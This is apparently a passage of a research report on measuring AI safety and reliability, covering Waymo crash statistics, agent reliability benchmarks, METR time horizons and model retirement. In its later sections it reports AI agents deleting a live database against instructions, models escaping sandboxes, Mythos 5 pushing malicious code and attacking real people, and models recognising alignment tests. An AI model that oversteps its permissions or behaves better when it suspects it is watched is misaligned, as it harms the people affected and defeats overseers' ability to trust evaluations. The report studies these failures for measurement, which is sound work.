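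Press coverage also favours sudden, dramatic events reported in English, so it often misses gradual or private harms. Reporting laws do little to correct this. The EU's AI Act requires some providers to report serious incidents but does not require authorities to publish the reports. California's law applies to a few leading developers and covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control.

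Mengesha and colleagues show how far a count can differ from a rate. They estimated how often a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it when US users sought support about suicide or self-harm. No company publishes that number, so they combined estimates of user numbers with OpenAI's figures on how many users show signs of suicidal planning and how well ChatGPT responds.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
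|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

The number of database entries rose sixfold while the estimated failure rate fell by 44%. The estimate is rough because it assumes other chatbots respond as ChatGPT does. After allowing for uncertainty in their inputs, Mengesha and colleagues found only a 59% probability that use had risen while the failure rate fell.

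### Testing a database against mandatory reports

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the AI Incident Database on self-driving vehicles. California provides an independent check because companies testing these vehicles there must report collisions within ten days and disclose their mileage every year.

The database had 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, reported a mean of 170 days after they happened. The distribution Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays has a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for most of the mean. Late reports can make a technology appear to be improving, because the most recent months always look safer than they will once all the reports are in.

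Abraham and colleagues calculated a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles by dividing 39 incidents by the 23.4 million autonomous miles that companies reported in California between December 2020 and November 2024. The rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month, which would roughly halve it over the four years. But the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had never changed, chance would produce a trend at least this strong, up or down, about 27% of the time.

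The figure of 1.67 is doubtful. The incidents came from several places, but the miles came only from California. The mileage also seems incomplete. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites company figures showing that Waymo alone drove 18.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, or about 1.5 million a month, but the highest monthly total in the data that Abraham and colleagues used is 1.05 million. California's disclosure rule applies to testing, so the total may leave out much of Waymo's commercial service.

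The 75 incidents are also a mixed group. They include one involving the Waze navigation app during a wildfire and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

Even the timing of incidents in the database matched the mandatory reports poorly, with a correlation of only 0.12 between the monthly counts. Abraham and colleagues also used each source to assign every month to a phase of risk, such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions in the state's records fell almost to zero, but the risk measure based on the database rose because of press coverage.

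### Why self-driving cars are easier to measure

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and opened its driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, also publishes its driverless mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, says in its statement *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's competitors publish little or none of theirs. Outsiders can therefore calculate a reliable driverless crash rate only for Waymo.

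The federal crash reports still need a lot of cleaning. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records from 2021 to 2024 and found only 977 separate incidents. Some crashes appeared more than once because, for example, Cruise and its owner, General Motors, had each reported them.

Companies also fill in the forms differently. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that Waymo enters "none" for the type of driver when a car is driverless, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Selecting only the "none" entries for 2021–2024 would therefore yield 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. Written accounts also leave out important facts. In at least 18% of the crashes in which an airbag inflated, the company's description did not mention it.

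The series also has a break in June 2025, when NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many very minor contacts. Any later fall in reported crashes per mile could therefore come partly from the new reporting threshold.

### Has Waymo's injury rate fallen?

Injury crashes are a better measure of change over time because companies had to report them under both the old and new rules. The table gives cumulative rates per million driverless miles.

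| Driverless miles | Data to | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 2023 | 0.42–0.56 | 2.78 | 80–85% lower |
| 170.7 million | December 2025 | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% lower |
| 271.3 million | June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The first row has a range because the sources differ. techyes' *Waymo driverless million mile safety compare human* (2023) reports three injury crashes, or 0.42 per million miles. Jang cites the published study's 80% reduction, which would fit four crashes.

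The gap between Waymo and human drivers hardly changed, even though the human benchmark did. Waymo adjusts the benchmark to match where its cars drive, so it is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The benchmark also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the overall benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the benchmark instead of 82%.

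Waymo's absolute rate is therefore a better guide to learning, and it has not clearly fallen since 2023. The early figure is imprecise, since three crashes in 7.1 million miles are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.09 to 1.23 crashes per million miles. By March 2026, Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026), enough to cover those first 7.1 million miles in less than two weeks.

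A better test is to compare the December 2025 and June 2026 editions of Waymo's data. For each edition, multiplying the published rates by the mileage in each city gives the number of injury crashes. The difference between the two counts is the number of injury crashes in the first half of 2026.

| City | Crashes to December 2025 | Per million miles | Crashes, January–June 2026 | Per million miles |
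|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 40 | 0.58 | 12 | 0.51 |
| San Francisco | 41 | 0.77 | 14 | 0.48 |
| Los Angeles | 34 | 0.90 | 24 | 0.82 |
| Austin | 7 | 0.65 | 4 | 0.39 |
| All four | 122 | 0.71 | 54 | 0.59 |

The table omits Atlanta, which was missing from the December totals. The rate fell in all four cities, while more of the driving took place in Los Angeles, where Waymo's rate is highest. At each city's earlier rate, the new miles would have produced about 69 injury crashes. There were 54, or 22% fewer. With counts this small, the true change could be anything from a 43% fall to a 9% rise. Any corrections Waymo made to its earlier data would also affect the difference.

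Other measures of harm are inconclusive. In the same four cities, the rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated rose from 0.28 to 0.33 per million miles. There had been three crashes causing serious injury or death by December 2025, and the June edition added none. If the rate of these crashes had not changed, there would still be about a 20% chance of seeing none in the new miles. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports, so some may still be missing from the count.

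Minor collisions would reveal a trend sooner because there are more of them. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) makes this point and says Waymo uses the rates of low-severity events to track long-term improvement. Outsiders cannot easily do the same because NHTSA changed the reporting threshold for these events.

### Does Waymo's record fit a learning curve?

Waymo's driverless mileage grew 38-fold between the first and last rows of the table of cumulative rates. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.3, the slow end of NIST's range, the cumulative injury rate would have fallen by two-thirds. Even if the true early rate was 1.23, the highest value consistent with three crashes, the rate would now be about 0.4, but it is actually 0.67.

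This does not show that Waymo stopped learning, because its cars moved into harder places. Los Angeles accounted for only 0.14 million driverless miles in 2023 but 29 million in the first half of 2026. Driverless mileage also understates the company's early experience. The 2020 paper covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars had already driven in self-driving mode with trained operators on board. A company that removes the human driver only when it considers the system safe enough will do much of its learning before the driverless record begins.

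Other drivers may also limit how far the rate can fall. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had been in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers. They had been in 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, and its cars are rarely the ones that hit the vehicle in front. In the more severe rear-end crashes that Jang examined, which covered all companies' driverless cars, the driverless car was struck about eight times as often as it struck another vehicle.

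Better software can prevent some of these crashes, for instance by braking less abruptly, but it cannot stop other people from following too closely. If that risk stays constant, Waymo's total injury rate could level off even while its own driving errors keep falling.

### The independent insurance-institute study

Most of the evidence so far comes from Waymo's own analysis. In July 2026, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS published an independent comparison, although it still relied on Waymo's mileage and crash reports. They read the written account of each crash from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They did this because companies report scrapes that ordinary drivers would ignore.

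Only 22% of the 736 crashes in the final sample passed that test. They included 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports this as 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The gap is too large to be explained by chance, since 64 crashes are consistent with a true rate between about 1.0 and 1.6.

| Area | Waymo's police-reportable crash rate compared with human drivers |
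|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |
| All four | 68% lower |

Waymo had driven relatively few miles in Austin, because it began limited operation there only in 2024. The figure is therefore weak evidence that Waymo was no safer than human drivers in the city.

IIHS found an injury crash rate 81% below that of human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's own estimate. The results for San Francisco differ much more. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different kinds of crash and different periods. Waymo also adjusts its benchmark for the streets its cars use and for unreported injuries, which IIHS did not.

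The IIHS method depends on judgement. Three researchers coded the accounts and discussed any case in which no two agreed. Jang used a language model to apply a similar rule to a closely matched set of reports. The model classified 26.8% of the crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for the IIHS researchers. That difference could raise a crash rate by about a quarter. Teoh and colleagues also say that reading every account is unsustainable as the number of crashes grows.

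The study provides good evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. But it gives one average for the whole period, so it does not show whether the cars improved between 2021 and 2024.

### Can the data separate software versions?

A learning curve for software would ideally give each version its own crash rate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) came closest to this. Jang wanted to help insurers price liability insurance for a self-driving service in a new city. He or she analysed 648 Waymo crashes in four cities from June 2025 to April 2026, and modelled the logarithm of the crash rate as a sum of effects for the city, the software version and driving conditions such as rain.

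The federal reports distinguish only three versions. A positive effect in the table means a higher estimated crash rate.

| Version label | Estimated effect | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5th generation, version 10 | +1.81 | 0.70 |
| 5th generation, version 9 | −0.82 | 0.70 |
| 6th generation, version 10 | −0.96 | 0.79 |

These effects probably reflect how much Waymo used each version, not how safe each one was. Taken literally, they mean that version 10 of the fifth generation crashed about 14 times as often per mile as version 9, and 16 times as often as the sixth generation. But version 10 accounts for about 99% of the crashes, and Jang didn't have the mileage for each version. If version 10 also drove 99% of the miles, it crashed no more often per mile than the others.

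The mileage by city is also uncertain. Jang split Waymo's total for the period among the cities using each city's share of all miles driven up to December 2025. This gives Austin 7.3 million miles for the whole period, but by Waymo's data, its cars drove 10.3 million miles there in the first half of 2026 alone. Austin's estimated rate of 10.15 reported crashes per million miles, the highest of the four cities, is therefore probably too high.

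A label such as "version 10" may also cover many smaller updates. Without mileage for each update, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether a particular change made the cars safer or how much the previous version's safety record still applies.

### Disengagements at four companies

Before self-driving cars had driven enough miles to produce many crashes, researchers often studied disengagements, in which a test car leaves autonomous mode. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 of them on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. For each company they fitted

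expected disengagements in a month = miles driven × e^(α + βt),

where t is the number of months since the start, α sets the initial rate and β is the monthly trend. A negative β means that disengagements per mile are falling. The halving times below are 0.693 divided by the size of β.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | No clear trend |
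| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | About 10 months |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | About 5 months |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | No clear trend |

Cruise and Pony AI showed clear declines. Waymo also appeared to improve, but its monthly counts varied more than they would if the events were independent, and after Pan and colleagues accounted for this, the improvement could have been due to chance. Waymo already had the lowest rate, so it may have fixed its most frequent problems before the period began. Zoox had driven too few miles for its flat trend to mean much.

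Cruise's halving time could be anywhere from about 7 to 14 months, and Pony AI's from 3 to 11. These are much shorter than those for airliner accidents, as expected early in a learning curve. But a disengagement is much less serious than a crash. Companies can also reduce disengagements without improving the software, by choosing easier routes or by telling test drivers to intervene less often. The count also leaves out dangerous manoeuvres in which the driver did not take over.

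A falling rate of common, minor failures, such as disengagements, does not guarantee that a company has removed the rare, severe ones. Cruise's disengagement rate fell steadily in 2018 and 2019, but in 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and the programme later shut down.

### Why these results may not apply to general-purpose AI

Waymo's record shows that an AI system can enter public service with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It provides much less evidence about how quickly a system improves with use. There are also several reasons to be cautious about applying the results to chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using software tools).

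The most basic difficulty is choosing a unit of exposure. Miles on city streets are roughly comparable, but people use general-purpose AI for almost anything. Pan and colleagues suggest counting hours of work or tool calls, the individual actions in which an agent uses another program. But an hour of drafting emails is much less dangerous than an hour of managing a hospital's database. As models improve, people may also give them harder and riskier tasks, which could keep the failure rate per hour high even if the models got better at every task.

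AI failures are also harder to detect than car crashes. A collision leaves physical evidence, and Waymo's sensors record it. If a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice, the company may never find out what happened next. Pan and colleagues argue that an agent has also failed if it reaches the right result through an unauthorized action. Someone who checked only the result would miss that failure.

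Waymo controls all its cars, limits where they drive and can correct a fault across the whole fleet. The developer of an AI model that people can download has no such control over the copies. Abraham and colleagues found this contrast between self-driving cars and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. Uber suspended its self-driving tests within days of a fatal crash in 2018, but thousands of copies of deepfake software had spread before any authority could respond. Abraham and colleagues' estimate of the risk from deepfakes rose in March 2022 and stayed high until their data ended in September 2025.

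Deliberate misuse also makes an AI accident rate hard to measure. Most road crashes are accidents, but some of the most serious harms from general-purpose AI come from people who are trying to cause them. Mengesha and colleagues could not determine whether AI-assisted cyberattacks were becoming more or less harmful per attempt, because attackers do not announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported.

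Better records could close some of these gaps. Pan and colleagues recommend that companies log each agent failure with its severity, the amount of use, the software version, and the tools and permissions involved. They know of no public field data recorded this way.

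## How much more reliable is each new generation of language models?

Companies publish almost nothing about how often language models fail in use, so researchers compare successive models mainly through tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on software tasks with checkable answers, the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. But *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found only small gains in reliability over 24 months of model releases. The findings differ partly because the second paper defines reliability as behaving consistently and predictably, rather than as failing less often.

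### Failed tasks and accidents

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and failing one harms nobody. In real use, a failure becomes an accident only if nobody catches it and it does damage. Suppose an agent fails on 5% of tasks, a reviewer catches 90% of the failures, and one in 20 of the uncaught failures causes harm. There will be one accident per 4,000 tasks. If a new model fails half as often and people stop checking its work as a result, there will be one accident per 800 tasks, five times the previous rate.

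Some failures have already caused harm. Rabanser and colleagues describe how an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

An agent can also pass a test while doing something dangerous. In one of their hypothetical examples, an airline's agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check. The caller is the account holder, so nothing goes wrong, but an impostor could have exploited the same lapse. Failures also differ in severity. Two agents might each fail on 20% of tasks, one by putting files in the wrong folder and the other by permanently deleting them.

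### Average accuracy and consistency

Most benchmarks report accuracy, the average share of tasks that a model completes. Two agents with the same accuracy can behave very differently when they repeat a task. In the table, one agent always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100, while the other has a 60% chance of completing each one.

| | Always the same 60 tasks | 60% chance on each task |
|---|---|---|
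| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks completed at least once in five attempts | 60% | 99% |
| Tasks completed in all five attempts | 60% | 8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

Users can learn which tasks to keep away from the first agent, but they can never fully rely on the second. The last row uses the formula of Rabanser and colleagues:

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks,

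where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails at everything therefore gets a perfect score. Chance also inflates the measure when there are few attempts. With five per task, the second agent would score about 0.23 on average instead of 0.04.

### Fifteen models over 24 months

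Rabanser and colleagues first circulated their study in February 2026. A revised version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative, changing bookings and issuing refunds for simulated customers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the remaining 26.

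Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time. They grouped 12 measures under four headings:

| Heading | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same result, follow similar steps and use similar resources |
| Robustness | How much accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, formats change or instructions are reworded |
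| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

The overall score, from 0 to 1, averages the first three. Safety stays separate because an average could hide rare but severe harm.

Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The components moved differently:

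- **Consistency** stayed low. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so every time. Smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.
- **Robustness** to tool failures and format changes was already near its maximum for most models. Rewording the instructions still reduced the accuracy of many, though the newest models did modestly better.
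- **Predictability** improved in one respect, because recent models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But on GAIA the newest models were no better at telling their successes from their failures, and some were worse.

These results are compatible with new models failing much less often than old ones. If an agent goes from always completing the same 60 of 100 tasks to always completing the same 90, its failures fall from 40 to 10 while its consistency score stays at 1. Two of the three robustness measures also had little room to rise. Neither point explains the low consistency, which matters to anyone who wants an agent to work unsupervised.

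The study also used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, on each benchmark. Where possible, the researchers ran models at the setting that minimizes random variation in their output, so agents in ordinary use may be even less consistent.

### How fast time horizons are growing

Kinniment and colleagues work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. To measure a model's time horizon, METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to human completion time, and finds the task length at which that rate is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the result measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish a "two-hour" task several times faster than a person would.

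METR (2026) estimated that the length of tasks models can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The November 2026 figure, a doubling every 3.6 months, implies roughly tenfold growth a year. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

The exact length of the time horizons is much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's earlier tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That set had few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long they take people instead of measuring it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But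 a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* reports that horizons on a second benchmark, made up of machine-learning problems, double every 4.8 months, which is fairly close to METR's pace. But it puts GPT-5's horizon at 14.5 hours, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's tasks.

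Progress also looks weaker on work that computers cannot score automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Ord's constant-hazard model

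A 50% success rate is far too low for most unsupervised work. To estimate how often a model fails on shorter tasks, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple formula:

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

t is the length of the task in human time and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The formula assumes a constant hazard rate, so the agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of human work, given that it has not failed already. This would make sense if a long task were a chain of steps and a mistake at any of them ruined the attempt. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, with h as the half-life.

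With h = 27 hours, the success rate on a one-hour task is 2^(−1/27), or 97.5%, so the agent fails about 2.5% of the time. On a 54-hour task it succeeds 25% of the time. The longest task that the agent completes with probability p is

t = h × log₂(1/p).

This gives a task length of 23 minutes for 99% success and about two minutes for 99.9%. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate requires a task about one-tenth as long.

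### Does the model fit?

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Given the 50% figure, a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. OpenAI's earlier o3 model had horizons of 92 and 20 minutes, and a constant hazard predicts 30 minutes for the second. Both models therefore did worse on short tasks than a constant hazard implies. The 80% figures come from METR's fitted curves, so this compares two curves and doesn't test the constant-hazard formula against raw results.

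Ord has since abandoned the assumption. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a later analysis of METR's data that fitted a more general formula, the Weibull distribution:

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant if k = 1 and declines during the task if k is below 1. Every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, and the value for people was 0.37. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout the task, but k hardly changed. The next table applies both versions to a 27-hour horizon.

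| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Declining hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on a one-hour task | 2.5% | 9% |
| Longest task with 80% success | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Longest task with 99% success | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |
| Longest task with 99.9% success | 2.3 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Success rate on a 54-hour task | 25% | 35% |

A two-second task is barely a task, so the fourth row mainly shows how far the formula extrapolates beyond the data. The type of curve METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull, but its 99% horizon is 20 times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% reliability are "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish them because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

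METR's repeated runs also conflict with the constant-hazard model, which implies that GPT-5 has the same chance of success on every task of a given length. METR normally runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. With equal chances of success, only 3–7% of these tasks would have six identical results, rather than about two-thirds, so tasks of equal length must differ greatly in difficulty for GPT-5.

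Differences in difficulty between tasks could alone produce a k below 1, even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. If each task has its own constant hazard, the average hazard still declines over time, because attempts at the hardest tasks tend to fail early and the attempts that remain are mostly on easier ones.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily with the logarithm of human time outside that range. If the risk of failure per minute of human time were constant, a 30-minute task would be far riskier than a two-minute one. Estimates for short tasks should therefore come from results on short tasks, not from a formula fitted mainly to longer ones.

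### Failure rates of successive models

Even a rough formula can translate growing horizons into falling failure rates. The next table does this for a one-hour task.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Failure rate, constant hazard | Failure rate, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.5 hours | 36% | 42% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.3 hours | 26% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | 13% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 6% | 14% |
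| Best public models (November 2026) | Up to 27 hours | 2.5% | 9% |

The last row uses METR's newer, harder tasks, so the gap between it and the row above does not measure progress since February. With a constant hazard, the failure rate on short tasks halves each time the horizon doubles, or about every 3.6 months at the current pace. With k = 0.6, the horizon must grow 3.2-fold to halve the failure rate, which takes about six months. Both figures are calculated from the formulas, not from counts of failures on one-hour tasks.

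Rule-breaking allows a more direct comparison. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues checked whether agents made unauthorised changes, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped identity checks or let customers talk them out of company policy. The newest models had markedly fewer violations than older ones. Wrong amounts remained the most common problem, and severe violations were rare. But each model made only 130 attempts, five at each of 26 tasks. Even if a model had no severe violations, by the rule of three its true rate could be as high as about 2.3%, or higher if repeated attempts at the same task tend to fail together.

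Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was less likely in controlled tests to escape sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that keep a program away from other systems (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). A loss of ability is unlikely to explain the change, because METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

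However, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute both found the earlier Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they had tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Part of the improvement since then may therefore come from correcting one model's fault, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, rather than from a steady trend across generations.

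### Why a falling rate can mislead

Developers can train a model to do well on a particular test. METR's original task set drew on a collection whose published descriptions list each task. *How to game the METR plot* points out that few of the tasks were between one and four hours long, and that many of those were cybersecurity contests. A company could therefore lengthen its model's horizon by training on such contests, even if the model improved little at other work. Training against a known fault is also the normal way to fix it, so a large fall in failures on one test may be genuine, but it is misleading as evidence about faults that nobody tested.

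Tests also become harder, which has the opposite effect. Once models pass nearly every task, a benchmark can no longer show which model is better, so researchers replace it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly used up. When the new tasks are harder, a better model may score no higher than the one before it, and the same can happen in everyday use. Broken tasks hide progress too. An agent that did everything correctly could still fail many of the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks because the answer key was wrong.

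The most serious problem for safety tests is that models may recognise them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which published the paper, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

Suppose a model breaks the rules in 1% of cases when it detects that it is being tested and in 30% when it does not. If it detects 30% of tests, its measured rate of rule-breaking is about 21%. If the next version detects 95% of tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to about 2.5%, although both versions break the rules in 30% of cases in real use, where there is no test to detect.

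It is unclear how much of the improvement in newer Claude models came from training and how much from the models recognising that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree on this. A model may also consider that a situation might be a test without acting on that idea.

Suspecting a test can even make a model's behaviour worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in July 2026 in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence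 even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, because it may not continue in real use.

### Reconciling the slow and fast findings

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like a thermometer's, so whether progress is "small" or "exponential" depends on the measure. If a model's success rate on equally long tasks rises from 90% to 99%, accuracy increases by nine percentage points, while failures fall tenfold. If the hazard is constant throughout a task, the time horizon also grows about tenfold.

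The studies also examined different kinds of work. METR measured its doubling time mostly on software tasks with clear criteria for success. Rabanser and colleagues tested web research and customer service, and they found more improvement on τ-bench, where the work is more structured, than on GAIA. The newest models they tested predate Mythos 5.2 and others released late in 2026, so their results could not show a recent acceleration.

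Even on METR's tasks, more capable models have not made equal gains at every level of reliability. The stable value of k means that newer models fail less often on tasks of every length, but failures on short tasks decline more slowly than the 50% horizon alone suggests. This agrees with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that agents still fail at tasks they can complete.

GPT-5's results on METR's tasks suggest that such failures affect only some tasks. It got the same result every time on about two-thirds of tasks near its horizon, so its outcome consistency there would be at least 0.67, even though it failed about half of all attempts. A customer who knew which third of the tasks it reliably completed could use it safely for those. On GAIA, however, the newest models' confidence was no better a guide to which tasks they would complete than earlier models' confidence had been.

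The best-supported conclusion is that failures on checkable tasks are falling fast, but researchers have not yet measured very high reliability. By the rule of three, they would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure to show that a model fails on fewer than 0.1% of tasks of a given kind. METR's January 2026 set contained only 228 tasks of all lengths.

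## Does replacing models every few months discard operating experience?

Replacing an AI model discards much of the statistical evidence that the old version was safe, because the new version may fail in different ways. The developer can preserve lessons about how the old model failed by storing them in tests, training data or incident records. How much of the evidence still counts depends on how sure assessors are that the new model is no worse. Developers can be wrong about that, as OpenAI was when it updated ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew the update within days.

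### How long models stay in service

The fourth generation of jet airliners entered service in 1988 and had made 293 million flights by the end of 2025. Boeing's figures imply that the original A320 family alone made about 190 million of those flights. By contrast, AI developers withdraw most models within one to two and a half years. The table draws on Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and similar pages from OpenAI and Google Cloud. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the start date comes from the model's technical name and can be slightly earlier than the public release.

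| Company | Model | Start | Retirement | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
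| OpenAI | GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | May 2024 | May 2025 | 12 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 |

The median for these 12 models is 16 months. OpenAI's retirement dates are still a few days or weeks away. Models can remain in use after retirement, since Amazon and Google set their own schedules for some of the Claude models they host, and OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated access to a model after its shutdown date.

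AI companies release new models much faster than they retire old ones. Claude Opus 4.1 came out less than three months after Opus 4, and GPT-5.1 came out just over three months after GPT-5. A model is therefore its company's newest for only a few months, and several versions are in use at once.

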